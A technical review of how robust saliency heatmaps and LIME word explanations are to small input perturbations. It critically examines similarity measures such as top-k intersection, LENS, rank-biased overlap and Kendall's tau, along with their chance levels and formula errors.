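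Random changes of size 8 left less than 30% of the top 1,000 pixels in common, on average, for all three methods. The top-k and mass-centre searches reduced both top-k intersection and rank correlation far more. In 2024, Kamath, Mittal and colleagues ran the same perturbations on SqueezeNet with integrated gradients in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*. The overlap was 31% after random noise, 9% after the mass-centre search and 5% after the top-k search. Two random sets of 1,000 pixels in a 227 by 227 image would overlap by about 2% on average, so the top-k search removed nearly all the agreement that this measure can detect.

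Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to change. Ghorbani and colleagues found similar instability in influence functions, which explain a prediction by identifying the training images that contributed most to it. After a perturbation of size 8 found by search, only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five on average.

The two measures missed some changes that a viewer would notice. The top-k and mass-centre searches got similar scores, but the mass-centre search changed the heatmaps more visibly. Random noise disturbed only small areas and left the heatmaps' overall shape mostly intact. The distance the centre of mass moved matched the visible change best. It can also miss visible changes, because two equal highlights at the left and right edges have the same centre of mass as a single highlight in the middle.

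### Why a small step can change the gradient

The gradient changes quickly where the model's output curves sharply. For example, the one-input model f(x) = 50x² has slope 100x, which is 0.5 at x = 0.005 and −0.5 at x = −0.005. The two inputs are only 0.01 apart and the output is 0.00125 at both, but the attributions have opposite signs.

The slope of this model changes at a rate of 100 everywhere. For a model with many inputs, the Hessian matrix H plays the role of this number. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope for feature i changes as feature j changes. For a short step δ, the change in the gradient is approximately

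∇f(x + δ) − ∇f(x) ≈ Hδ

The largest absolute eigenvalue of H is the greatest factor by which H can lengthen a step, so the gradient can change by at most about this value times the length of the step. A step of length 0.01 and an eigenvalue of 100 give a change of up to 1, as in the example. A step of the same length in another direction may hardly change the gradient.

In a ReLU network, the gradient changes only at the kinks, so the Hessian is zero almost everywhere and can't guide a search for images that change the heatmap. Ghorbani and colleagues replaced each ReLU with a smooth curve of nearly the same shape during the search. The images they found also changed the original network's heatmaps.

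They also argue that images are vulnerable because they have so many inputs. Their simplest model is S = g(w·x), where w is a list of d weights with length 1 and g is a curved function. If the weights are equal in size and every input moves by ε in the direction that raises w·x, then w·x rises by ε√d. If the inputs move in random directions, the typical change is ε. A colour image of 227 by 227 pixels has 154,587 inputs, so the chosen directions have about 393 times the effect of random ones. For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 inputs, the factor is about 55. This fits the finding that CIFAR-10 heatmaps were harder to change than ImageNet ones.

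However, this model cannot explain why the heatmaps changed. Its gradient is always w multiplied by a single number, so all the attributions grow or shrink together and the heatmap is the same after rescaling. The pixels' ranking by attribution can change only if the network has several units whose relative influence depends on the input. Ghorbani and colleagues also analyse a two-layer network, in which the direction that most changes the explanation can differ from the one that most changes the prediction. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, they found that the two directions were roughly at right angles, which helps to explain how a heatmap can change while the class stays the same.

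### Whether random noise is as damaging as a search

Kamath and colleagues argue that much of the apparent instability comes from the measures. In their view, top-k intersection penalizes a shift of one or two pixels so heavily that random noise can look as damaging as a perturbation found by deliberate search.

Their results only partly support this. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing, random noise reduced the overlap of the top 100 pixels to 54%, slightly lower than the 56% after the mass-centre search, but the top-k search reduced it to 38%. On Flower, a set of flower photographs, the overlap was 82% after random noise and 18% after the top-k search.

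Kamath and colleagues also used different amounts of noise for each dataset, allowing each pixel to change by 30% of the full brightness range on MNIST, 10% on Fashion-MNIST and about 3% on Flower. Flower had the least noise and kept the largest overlap, but the amount of noise does not fully explain the results, because MNIST had the most noise and still kept a 74% overlap, more than Fashion-MNIST.

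### Counting near misses

Kamath and colleagues propose a family of measures called LENS, for "locality-sensitive". These measures count a top pixel as matched if the other heatmap has a top pixel nearby. Let S be the set of the k most important pixels in the original heatmap and T the corresponding set after the perturbation. Widening a set by w means adding every pixel within w rows and w columns of a member, so that each pixel grows into a square with sides of 2w + 1. With N(S) and N(T) for the widened sets,

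w-LENS-precision = (number of pixels in both S and N(T)) / k

w-LENS-recall = (number of pixels in both T and N(S)) / k

Precision is the share of the original top pixels that have a new top pixel nearby, and recall is the share of the new top pixels that have an original one nearby. Search engine researchers use the two names the other way round. With w = 0, both measures equal top-k intersection.

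Suppose the ten most important pixels form a vertical line, and the perturbation moves the line one column to the right. Top-k intersection falls to 0, but both 1-LENS measures stay at 1. If the line moves two columns, the 1-LENS measures also fall to 0, while the 2-LENS measures stay at 1. The measures therefore still have a cut-off, and its position depends on the chosen tolerance w.

Precision and recall can also differ a lot. If the original top pixels form a compact patch and the new ones are scattered across the image, precision is high because most pixels in the patch have a new pixel nearby. Recall is low because most of the new pixels are far from the patch.

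For rank correlation, Kamath and colleagues replace each pixel's attribution with the average over the square around that pixel, then calculate Spearman's rho or Kendall's tau as usual. They prove that this smoothing never increases the Euclidean distance between two heatmaps, so the limit based on the Hessian still holds. Smoothing raised both correlations on every dataset where they made the comparison.

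Smoothing keeps the average correlation between unrelated heatmaps of pure noise at zero, whereas widening does not. However, smoothing makes individual scores vary more. In an image of 28 by 28 pixels, smoothing over three-by-three squares roughly doubles the typical size of a chance correlation, from 0.04 to 0.08.

### What tolerance does to the scores

The old and new measures can differ greatly. After the top-k search on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, top-k intersection was near 40%, but 1-LENS-precision was above 90%. In one example from Flower, top-k intersection was 0.14. Widening by one pixel gave a recall of 0.25 and a precision of 0.37, and widening by two pixels gave 0.40 and 0.62.

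The table shows averages from the paper's appendix for integrated gradients on ordinary models. The number of top pixels is 100 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 1,000 for the other two datasets.

| Dataset and width | Perturbation | Top-k intersection | LENS-recall | LENS-precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, w = 1 | top-k search | 46% | 62% | 94% |
| | random | 74% | 88% | 98% |
| Fashion-MNIST, w = 1 | top-k search | 38% | 91% | 94% |
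| | random | 54% | 94% | 95% |
| Flower, w = 2 | top-k search | 18% | 41% | 51% |
| | random | 82% | 97% | 97% |
| ImageNet, w = 3 | top-k search | 5% | 28% | 32% |
| | random | 31% | 85% | 85% |

The ImageNet results are the best argument for tolerating small shifts. Random noise appears severe under top-k intersection, where the overlap is 31%, but the LENS scores of 85% fit the observation that such noise leaves the overall shape of a heatmap intact. The top-k search still scores only about 30% under LENS, so LENS clearly separates the two kinds of perturbation.

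On Fashion-MNIST, the shift-tolerant measure barely distinguishes the search from random noise. Precision is 94% after the search and 95% after random noise, compared with 38% and 54% by top-k intersection. Kamath and colleagues conclude that the search made mostly local changes. Alternatively, the measure may be too lenient on small images to detect larger changes.

The MNIST results also show why precision alone is not enough. After the top-k search, precision was 94% but recall was only 62%. The other 38% of the new top pixels were more than one pixel away from any original top pixel, so the highlights had not simply shifted by a pixel.

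None of these scores is a worst case for LENS, because the search was designed to change the importance of the original top pixels, without considering their neighbours. Kamath and colleagues also tried a search that targeted 1-LENS-precision directly, but it was weaker than the original search, even when measured by 1-LENS-precision. They infer that attacks on such measures may require fundamentally different ideas. Until someone finds a better search, a high LENS score does not rule out a small perturbation that moves the highlights far away.

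### The chance level of a widened set

Widening also makes it easier for unrelated heatmaps to match. Images in MNIST and Fashion-MNIST have 784 pixels, so the chance level of top-k intersection with k = 100 is 100/784, or 13%. The chance level of LENS-precision is the share of the image that the widened set N(T) covers, if the original top pixels are equally likely to be anywhere.

The share of the image that the widened pixels cover, and therefore the chance level, depends on how the pixels are arranged. A compact block of 10 by 10 pixels grows to 12 by 12 when widened by one pixel on each side, which raises the chance level only to 18%. If the 100 pixels are in random positions, their widened squares cover about 69% of the image. If they form a regular grid with gaps of two pixels, the squares cover the whole image, and every other heatmap gets a perfect score.

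Real heatmaps usually concentrate on the object, which raises the chance level further. Suppose the object fills a 20 by 20 pixel area, about half the image, and two unrelated heatmaps each put their top 100 pixels at random within it. They will share 25% of those pixels on average, but their 1-LENS-precision will be about 91%.

Rescaling the observed score as (score − chance) / (1 − chance) shows how much of the improvement remains after correcting for chance. The rescaled score is 0 at the chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. The table applies this to the Fashion-MNIST scores after the top-k search, which were 38% and 94%.

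| Arrangement of the top pixels | Chance level, top-k | Chance level, 1-LENS-precision | Rescaled top-k | Rescaled 1-LENS-precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compact block | 13% | 18% | 0.29 | 0.92 |
| Random positions in the image | 13% | 69% | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Random positions on the object | 25% | 91% | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Regular grid | 13% | 100% | 0.29 | undefined |

Most of the gain remains in the first two rows, but little remains in the third. Integrated gradients with a black baseline gives no importance to black pixels, so heatmaps of clothing on a black background probably resemble the third row more than the second. But the top pixels in these heatmaps form clumps, which lowers the chance level. How much of the gain is real can't be determined from the published averages. A simple check would be to calculate LENS between the heatmaps of different images and use the average as the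 chance level.

The same problem affects larger images. Flower images are 128 by 128 pixels, so with k = 1,000 and w = 2 the chance level is about 8% for a compact block and 79% for random positions. The score of 0.62 in the Flower example lies between these levels, so whether it exceeds chance depends on how the pixels are arranged.

On ImageNet, with w = 3, the LENS score expected by chance is about 61% for random positions in the whole image, but 98% for random positions on an object that fills a quarter of it. A score of 85% after random noise is therefore good evidence that the highlights stayed in the same general area, but weaker evidence that each stayed within three pixels of its original place. After the top-k search, the score was about 30%, which means that many highlights had left the area.

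### Choosing pixels that are spread out

Kamath and colleagues argue that instability also arises because the top pixels cluster in one small region, even when several parts of the image matter. To address this, they take the most important pixel, exclude its neighbours, take the most important remaining pixel, and repeat until they have k pixels. This changes the explanation as well as the measure, because the user sees a different set of pixels.

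For the Flower example, the spaced pixels gave a top-k intersection of 0.22 and a 2-LENS-recall of 0.95. Kamath and colleagues call the rise from the original 0.14 to 0.95 a drastic leap.

Most of this increase may be due to chance agreement, because pixels that cannot touch one another must spread over a large area. On a 784-pixel image, even a tightly packed grid of 100 pixels with one-pixel gaps covers 441 pixels, or 56% of the image, after each pixel is widened by one pixel on each side.

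The scores also respond very little to the perturbation:

| LENS-recall with spaced pixels | Top-k search | Mass-centre search | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, w = 1 | 66% | 62% | 68% |
| Fashion-MNIST, w = 1 | 84% | 80% | 83% |
| Flower, w = 2 | 95% | 94% | 97% |
| ImageNet, w = 3 | 73% | 72% | 87% |

On Flower, ordinary top-k intersection ranges from 18% to 82% across these perturbations, but the spaced version varies by only three or four percentage points. On Fashion-MNIST, the spaced version shows slightly more damage from random noise than from the top-k search. A measure that gives nearly the same score for every perturbation is of little use for judging stability. The spaced version shows a clear gap between the searches and random noise only on ImageNet.

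### What viewers thought

Kamath and colleagues also tested whether tolerance matches human judgement. They showed people a Flower image with its heatmaps before and after a perturbation, in random order, and asked whether the maps related to the image and whether one differed. They report that 70% of the answers agreed with 3-LENS-precision and 30% with top-k intersection.

The survey grouped answers in a way that favours LENS. It counted only a preference for the original heatmap as agreement with top-k intersection. Agreement with LENS included answers that the maps were the same, that they were different but both related to the image, and that the perturbed one was better. A viewer who thought the two maps were clearly different could therefore count as supporting a measure that rates them as similar. The survey suggests that many perturbed heatmaps still looked plausible, but it does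 not show that they looked unchanged.

### Models trained on perturbed images

Adversarial training shows a model images that someone has altered to cause mistakes, and teaches it to classify them correctly. It also made heatmaps more stable on the smaller datasets. After the top-k search, the top-k intersection for integrated gradients rose from 18% to 59% on Flower and from 38% to 74% on Fashion-MNIST, but only from 46% to 54% on MNIST. (Training aimed at the attributions themselves gave broadly similar results.)

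Kamath and colleagues report that this advantage disappears on larger datasets. They base this on tests of ResNet-50, a larger image classifier, using ImageNet images with random noise.

| Explanation method | Top-k, ordinary model | Top-k, adversarially trained | 3-LENS-recall, ordinary model | 3-LENS-recall, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 38% | 17% | 79% | 72% |
| Integrated gradients | 26% | 19% | 71% | 73% |
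| DeepLIFT | 29% | 56% | 76% | 97% |

Integrated gradients are more stable on the ordinary model than on the adversarially trained one when measured by top-k intersection, but slightly less stable when measured by LENS. DeepLIFT is an exception to the general conclusion, because adversarial training made its attributions more stable by both measures.

The large gains on the smaller datasets were against perturbations found by search, while the ImageNet test used random noise, so the tests differed in more than dataset size. Under random noise, adversarial training lowered the top-k intersection on MNIST too, from 74% to 69%, but raised it on Flower from 82% to 90%.

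On the ordinary ResNet-50, a tolerance of three pixels raised the scores of all six explanation methods in the paper's appendix but did not change their ranking, with the gradient first and layer-wise relevance propagation last. Someone choosing among these methods would therefore have made the same choice with top-k intersection as with 3-LENS-recall, although the scores look very different. Spacing out the pixels, however, moved the gradient from first place to fourth.

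### Searched and natural noise in medical images

Perturbations also arise without an attacker, for example when a hospital compresses its scans. *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, by Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues, compared a top-k search with three kinds of natural noise: lower contrast, JPEG compression and speckle noise (a grainy distortion from sensors). The study tested ten explanation methods on eight classifiers, using images of skin lesions, retinas and chest X-rays. The search could change each pixel by at most 2 on the scale from 0 to 255, a quarter of the limit in the 2017 experiment.

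The study compared heatmaps using Euclidean distance, SSIM and convolution density agreement, a new measure with some tolerance for small shifts. To compute the new measure, each heatmap is first averaged over squares of three by three pixels and rescaled to sum to one. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two resulting heatmaps, treated as probability distributions, is then subtracted from 1. The divergence is 0 if the heatmaps are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

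Diffuse heatmaps can score high on density agreement by chance. Two heatmaps filled with unrelated random numbers between 0 and 1 would score about 0.99, because averaging makes both nearly uniform. A score of 0.75 therefore does not mean three-quarters agreement, and a method with diffuse heatmaps has an advantage over one with sharp highlights.

These are the results for a ResNet-50 on skin lesions with two of the methods, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM++ (a variant of Grad-CAM):

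| Perturbation | SmoothGrad: density agreement | SSIM | Euclidean distance | Grad-CAM++: density agreement | SSIM | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k search | 0.78 | 0.62 | 9.5 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 50.1 |
| Lower contrast | 0.77 | 0.62 | 9.5 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 9.3 |
| JPEG compression | 0.77 | 0.61 | 9.6 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 25.9 |
| Speckle noise | 0.75 | 0.61 | 9.6 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 25.3 |

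SmoothGrad is more stable than Grad-CAM++ against the search on all three measures. Under JPEG compression and speckle noise, Grad-CAM++ scores better on density agreement and SSIM, but SmoothGrad has the lower Euclidean distance. A hospital concerned about compression and one concerned about tampering could reasonably choose different methods.

SmoothGrad's scores are suspiciously similar across four very different perturbations, with an SSIM of 0.61 or 0.62 and a distance between 9.5 and 9.6. SmoothGrad relies on random noise, so unless the researchers fixed the random seed, much of the measured change may come from rerunning the method rather than from the perturbations.

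The comparison between noise found by the search and natural noise is also uneven. The search kept only images whose predicted class stayed the same, but natural noise was applied to the whole test set. The classifier's accuracy fell from 91% to 77% with JPEG compression and to 73% with speckle noise, so some explanations probably changed because the prediction did. Lower contrast is the fairest comparison because accuracy fell only to 90%. Grad-CAM++ was much more stable under lower contrast than under the search, while SmoothGrad scored about the same under both.

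The measures give even more conflicting results for vision transformers, a newer type of image classifier. Repetto and colleagues used two explanation methods designed for these models, AttnLRP and LibraGrad. For a standard vision transformer on JPEG-compressed images of skin lesions, LibraGrad had the higher density agreement (0.79 against 0.59), but AttnLRP had the higher SSIM (0.76 against 0.42) and the smaller Euclidean distance (12 against 71). Repetto and colleagues take this to mean that LibraGrad better preserves the location of the important regions, while AttnLRP better preserves individual pixel values. That may be right, but LibraGrad would also score higher on density agreement if its heatmaps were more diffuse.

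## Word explanations from LIME under nine similarity measures

A perturbed image keeps the same pixel positions, so its heatmap covers the same features as the original's, but a perturbed text may contain different words. If "puked" replaces "vomit", the new explanation cannot include "vomit". Many measures count this as a change in the explanation, even if "puked" gets the same importance that "vomit" had.

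Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, tested how much the choice of similarity measure matters for LIME's word explanations. They used LIME to explain the predictions of DistilBERT, a small language model, on two classification tasks. One dataset contains tweets labelled for gender bias, averaging 11 words. The other contains patients' descriptions of their symptoms, averaging 29 words, from which the model predicts a diagnosis. LIME makes perturbed copies of a text by deleting random words, and its explanation is a list of words ordered by importance.

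### A search that stops at a threshold

The search for a perturbed text comes from *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (Burger, Chen and Le, 2023). It ranks the words by how much the model's output changes when each one is removed. It skips function words such as "the". It also skips the words that matter most in the original explanation, because replacing them would naturally change the explanation. For each remaining word, it tries substitutes with similar uses and keeps the one that most reduces the similarity between the old and new explanations. The model must still predict the same class.

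In the 2025 experiment, the search succeeds once the similarity falls to a set threshold, and fails if it runs out of words or permitted replacements. The similarity measure therefore both guides the search and determines whether it succeeds. A high success rate makes LIME look unstable.

The nine measures were the Jaccard index, Kendall's tau and Spearman's footrule, each with and without weights, and rank-biased overlap (RBO) with three settings. "Spearman" here means the footrule, which sums the differences in rank, not Spearman's rho. The weighted versions give more influence to words that had large weights in the original explanation. Testing each measure at four thresholds on batches of 50 texts required 1,800 searches per dataset. Burger and colleagues left out a third dataset of film reviews, which would have taken about 125 days on one graphics processor.

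The table shows the share of searches that succeeded.

| Measure | Tweets, 30% | Tweets, 40% | Tweets, 50% | Tweets, 60% | Symptoms, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Jaccard | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Spearman | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Weighted Kendall | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Weighted Spearman | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
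| RBO, p = 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| RBO, p = 0.7 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| RBO, p = 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Weighted Jaccard | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

At the 50% threshold, the same method on the same tweets is unstable every time according to Kendall and never according to weighted Jaccard. (The rates for tweets fit a batch of 42 texts rather than 50, so 0.07 probably means three texts.)

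Each row comes from its own search, so the measures were not applied to the same perturbed texts. In one example that allows a direct comparison, a patient writes about heartburn, choking and vomiting, and the search changes "lot" to "lots" in one place and "vomit" to "puked". The similarity between the explanations before and after these changes is 0.90 by weighted Jaccard, 0.75 by RBO with p = 0.5, 0.72 by Jaccard, 0.50 by Spearman and 0.10 by Kendall. At a threshold of 60%, the change would count as a success only under Spearman and Kendall.

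### Rank-biased overlap, step by step

Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A similarity measure for indefinite rankings*, designed RBO for lists such as search engine results, which may share only some of their entries. It takes the top d entries of both lists, calculates the share they have in common, and repeats this for every depth d:

RBO = (1 − p) · sum over d of p^(d−1) · (share in common at depth d)

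The setting p lies between 0 and 1. A small p puts most of the weight on the top of the list.

Here is the calculation for the six most important words in the heartburn example, with p = 0.5.

| Depth | Original | Perturbed | Share in common | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heartburn | heartburn | 1/1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | eat | choking | 1/2 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| 3 | vomit | puked | 1/3 | 0.125 | 0.042 |
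| 4 | choking | eat | 3/4 | 0.063 | 0.047 |
| 5 | feel | like | 3/5 | 0.031 | 0.019 |
| 6 | lot | pain | 3/6 | 0.016 | 0.008 |

The contributions add up to 0.74. "Heartburn" alone accounts for two thirds of this at the first depth.

The formula as printed in 2025 stops at the end of the list, so identical lists can score too low when p is large. With p = 0.9, the weights of the first six depths add up to 0.47, so two identical six-word explanations would score only 0.47, and the search would succeed at the 50% threshold before changing any words.

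The published scores show that Burger and colleagues calculated RBO with an extra term, p^n times the share in common at the last depth n. *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates* (Burger, Walter and Le, 2024), an earlier version of the work, includes this term in its formula. With it, identical lists score 1, and the heartburn example rises to 0.748, which matches the reported 0.75. The 2024 paper also reports similarities of 28.9% and 26.5% for two eight-word examples. The formula with the extra term gives exactly these values, while the shorter formula gives 28.5% and 26.3%. The 2025 formula is therefore incomplete, but this does not affect the RBO results.

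The 2023 paper uses RBO because it gives more weight to higher ranks and can handle lists with different words or lengths. The paper also says that RBO accounts for each feature's importance, which is only partly true. RBO's weights depend on rank alone, so if the weight of "heartburn" fell from 1.77 to 0.60 and the order stayed the same, RBO would still be 1.

### What RBO measures at p = 0.5

The success rates for RBO with p = 0.5 are 0.40 for tweets and 0.24 for symptoms at both the 50% and 60% thresholds. The rates are the same at both thresholds because of the RBO formula.

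If the top word keeps its place, it is among the top d words of both lists at every depth d, so the lists share at least 1/d of their words at that depth. Adding up the weighted shares gives an RBO of at least ln 2, about 0.69, however much the rest of the list changes. If another word takes first place, the first depth contributes nothing and the remaining depths contribute at most 0.50, so no pair of explanations can score between 0.50 and 0.69.

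Both thresholds therefore test whether the search pushed the top word out of first place. A success rate of 0.40 means it did so for 40% of the tweets, which is easier to interpret than "50% similarity" and is probably what a reader of the explanation most wants to know.

### The same threshold on different scales

The other measures give different meanings to the same threshold. A useful comparison is the average score of an explanation that puts the same words in random order, since such an explanation tells the reader nothing about which words matter:

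| Measure | 11 words | 29 words |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall, as printed | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| RBO, p = 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| RBO, p = 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Spearman | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| RBO, p = 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Jaccard | 1 | 1 |

For RBO with p = 0.9, a random order of 11 words scores 0.62 on average, which is above every threshold in the experiment. LIME's explanations also leave out function words, which shortens the list, and for eight words the random average rises to 0.71. The low success rates in this row are weak evidence about LIME, because a random ranking would often count as stable. For Spearman, a threshold of 30% requires less agreement than chance.

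The Jaccard index ignores order, so when the explanation lists every word, only replaced words can lower it. Replacing m of n words gives a similarity of (n − m)/(n + m), so a third of the words must be replaced to reach 50%. In their 2024 paper, Burger and colleagues note that current search methods cannot consistently replace that many words while preserving the context. Yet the success rates under Jaccard at this threshold were 0.88 and 0.98, with only 22% and 17% of the words replaced on average. Perhaps the replaced words made up a larger share of the explanation than of the text, because the explanation omits function words. The perturbation or LIME's random sampling may also have added other words to LIME's list or removed them.

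Low thresholds are also a problem because the search has to change more of the text to reach them. In one example about headaches, replacing "pain" with "agony" was enough to reach the 60% threshold. The 30% threshold took seven replacements and produced the phrase "I ai strived taking over-the-counter agony relievers". A large change in the explanation is then poor evidence of instability, because the change in the input was not small.

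### The formula printed as Kendall's tau

The formula that Burger and colleagues print for their Kendall measure counts the positions where the two lists have different words, so the similarity is the share of positions with the same word. They describe the measure as counting pairs of words in reversed order, which would be correct but is not what the formula does.

This is a different measure. Suppose a new word enters at the top of a ten-word list and pushes everything else down by one place. Every position now holds a different word, so the similarity is 0, although the words that remain are all in the same order. The formula can also reverse the verdict of Kendall's tau:

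| Change to a ten-word list | Share of matching positions | Actual Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Every word in an odd position swaps with the next word | 0 | 0.78 |
| The first and last words swap | 0.80 | 0.24 |

Kendall's tau treats the first change as much smaller, because it reverses only five of the 45 pairs, while the second reverses 17.

The published scores suggest that the software used the printed formula. In the heartburn example, five of the top six positions differ, but only one of the three pairs of shared words is reversed ("eat" and "choking"). The reported similarity for the whole list was 0.10. The 2024 paper also divides by the length of the list, n, which is the largest possible number of differing positions, whereas the largest possible number of reversed pairs is n(n − 1)/2.

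Burger and colleagues conclude that Kendall's tau is extremely sensitive and useless in this setting, but their experiment tested position matching instead, so it gives no reason to avoid Kendall's tau. Their criticism is fair for position matching, which a single inserted word can reduce to zero.

### When no success does not mean stability

Weighted Jaccard has the opposite problem. One of the eight-word examples explains a text that begins "i love dogs! though i wish mine was more helpful while i play tennis" and ends with "fetching balls". The search changed only one word, replacing "play" with "toy". "Tennis" then rose from seventh place (weight 0.04) to first (weight 3.04), ahead of "dogs".

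A reader would now see a different main reason for the prediction, but weighted Jaccard ignores order and uses the weights from the original explanation. The only word that disappeared, "play", had about 1% of the original weight, so the score stays close to 1. The search also avoids replacing the words with the most weight, which makes a low score even harder to reach. The success rate of 0 at the 50% threshold is therefore weak evidence that LIME is stable.

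A better search can also succeed where another search had no successes. *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (Burger and Walter, 2025) compares the original search, which makes one replacement at a time, with a genetic algorithm. The genetic algorithm keeps a population of ten perturbed texts, combines parts of the best ones and makes further replacements, for up to ten generations. The comparison used 20 texts from each dataset.

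For weighted Jaccard on tweets, the success rate at the 60% threshold rose from 0 to 0.29. For RBO with p = 0.5 on symptoms, the rate at the 30% threshold rose fivefold, from 0.09 to 0.45. The samples are small, but these increases suggest that success rates depend heavily on the search. The rates are at best a lower limit on how often a damaging perturbation exists.

The replacements also need checking. In one text about a skin rash, the original search replaced "knees" with "hips" and succeeded at the 50% threshold. The replacement met the search's constraints because the two words are used in similar ways, but it changes where the patient's rash is, so the explanation might reasonably change too.

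### Giving credit for synonyms

Burger and colleagues propose synonym weighting to stop measures from penalizing a replacement such as "puked" for "vomit". They give each replaced word and its substitute a synonymy score between 0 and 1, where 1 means the same word. The score is the cosine similarity between the two words' GloVe vectors, which are learned from which words occur together.

For the Jaccard index, each pair adds its synonymy score to the number of shared words. In the heartburn example, the two top-six lists contain nine different words and share three, so the Jaccard index is 0.33. If "vomit" and "puked" had a synonymy score of 0.8, the index would rise to 3.8/9, or 0.42.

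For Spearman, the weighting divides the distance between a word's old rank and its substitute's new rank by the synonymy score, up to a maximum, so the same change in rank counts for more when the synonym is weaker. The table shows the success rates at the 50% threshold before and after weighting.

| Measure | Tweets, before | Tweets, after | Symptoms, before | Symptoms, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
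| Kendall | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Jaccard | 0.88 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.08 |
| Spearman | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.92 | 0 |
| RBO, p = 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| RBO, p = 0.7 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| RBO, p = 0.9 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.08 | 0 |

Burger and colleagues take the large drops as evidence that the Jaccard and Spearman scores reflected properties of the measures rather than changes in meaning. They advise being suspicious of earlier conclusions about instability that relied on these two measures.

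However, the way they tested the weighting almost guarantees a large drop for Jaccard. They applied it only after the original search had finished, and that search stops as soon as it reaches the threshold. In Burger and Walter's smaller experiment, successful searches at the 50% threshold ended with an average Jaccard index of 0.45 to 0.48. If every lost word has a substitute in the new list, synonym weighting raises the index from J to

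J + s(1 − J)/2

where s is the average synonymy. A score of 0.48 becomes 0.69 if s is 0.8. Even if s is only 0.2, which hardly describes a synonym, the score becomes 0.53 and the success turns into a failure. A fair test would let the search continue under the weighted measure and see whether it could still reach 50%.

The drop for Spearman probably comes more from pairing the words than from synonymy. Without pairing, a missing word has no new rank, and the paper suggests a penalty of half the list's length, which is 5 for ten words. With pairing, a substitute that moves by one place and has a synonymy of 0.8 adds only 1.25. A substitute that keeps the old word's rank adds nothing, whatever the synonymy, so even replacing "good" with "frog" would add nothing if "frog" had the same rank.

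RBO with p = 0.5 does not change at this threshold, which fits the earlier result that it depends only on whether the top word lost first place. The search avoids replacing the top word, so that word has no substitute that could receive credit.

The size of the correction also depends on the source of the synonyms. GloVe gives high scores to words that occur in similar contexts, which can include opposites. Burger and colleagues note that even unrelated words such as "good" and "frog" will probably get a score above zero. They expect other methods could estimate synonymy better.

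Synonym weighting corrects some of the measures' errors, but it also hides some real instability. Matching "vomit" with "puked" is a correction, because both words have the same role in the sentence and a reader would treat them as the same reason. But weighted Jaccard also counts synonyms as a match when their importance has changed. If "pain" ranked first and its substitute "agony" ranks last, the pair still counts as almost a full match, although the main reason for the prediction has disappeared.

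A simpler solution would be to treat each pair as one feature and then apply an ordinary measure. In the heartburn example, this raises the RBO of the top six words from 0.75 to 0.82. The swap between "eat" and "choking" still counts, as it should. The degree of synonymy measures how much the input changed, so it is more useful for deciding whether to accept a replacement.

### The noise floor

LIME's explanations vary between runs even when the text is unchanged. In a stability test, a threshold for counting an explanation as changed is therefore informative only if this variation alone rarely reaches it.

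In their 2023 paper, Burger and colleagues estimated this variation by comparing explanations based on 1,000 to 7,000 samples with one based on the default of 5,000. The average similarity was 82.0% for tweets, 84.0% for symptoms and 71.5% for film reviews. These figures combine the effects of rerunning LIME and changing its settings, but they show that similarity can fall by 16 to 28.5 percentage points even when the text is unchanged. The 2024 paper cites this result as the reason for setting no threshold above 60%.

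The 2023 paper also compares results on perturbed texts with results from reruns on unchanged texts. The table shows how many of the top words stayed in the top k for DistilBERT, with k set to 2 for tweets, 3 for symptoms and 5 for film reviews.

| Treatment of the text | Tweets | Symptoms | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Random words replaced | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
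| Search steered by Euclidean distance | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Search steered by RBO | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

The RBO search always lowers the overlap below the noise floor, so it finds some instability beyond LIME's own variation. But for film reviews, 17 of the 25 percentage points lost under this search are also lost when LIME is rerun on unchanged text. Replacing random words in the reviews has no visible effect beyond the noise. For tweets, random replacement lowers the overlap nearly as much as the RBO search, and the search guided by Euclidean distance lowers it more.

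The noise floor also depends on the measure. If a rerun swapped neighbouring words in pairs throughout a ten-word list, the Jaccard index would be 1 and Spearman 0.80, but the share of matching positions would be 0. An average similarity of 82% therefore does not justify a 60% threshold for all nine measures. Burger and colleagues attribute Kendall's success rate of nearly 100% to LIME's own variation. That is plausible, but confirming it would require knowing what share of reruns fall below each threshold under the same formula.

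Even that share would underestimate the effect of noise on a search, which tries many replacements, calculates a new LIME explanation for each, and keeps the replacement whose explanation has the lowest similarity to the original. If only 5% of reruns on an unchanged text fall below the threshold, and the noise is independent each time, a search that tries 50 replacements with no real effect has a probability of 1 − 0.95^50, or 92%, of finding at least one that falls below it.

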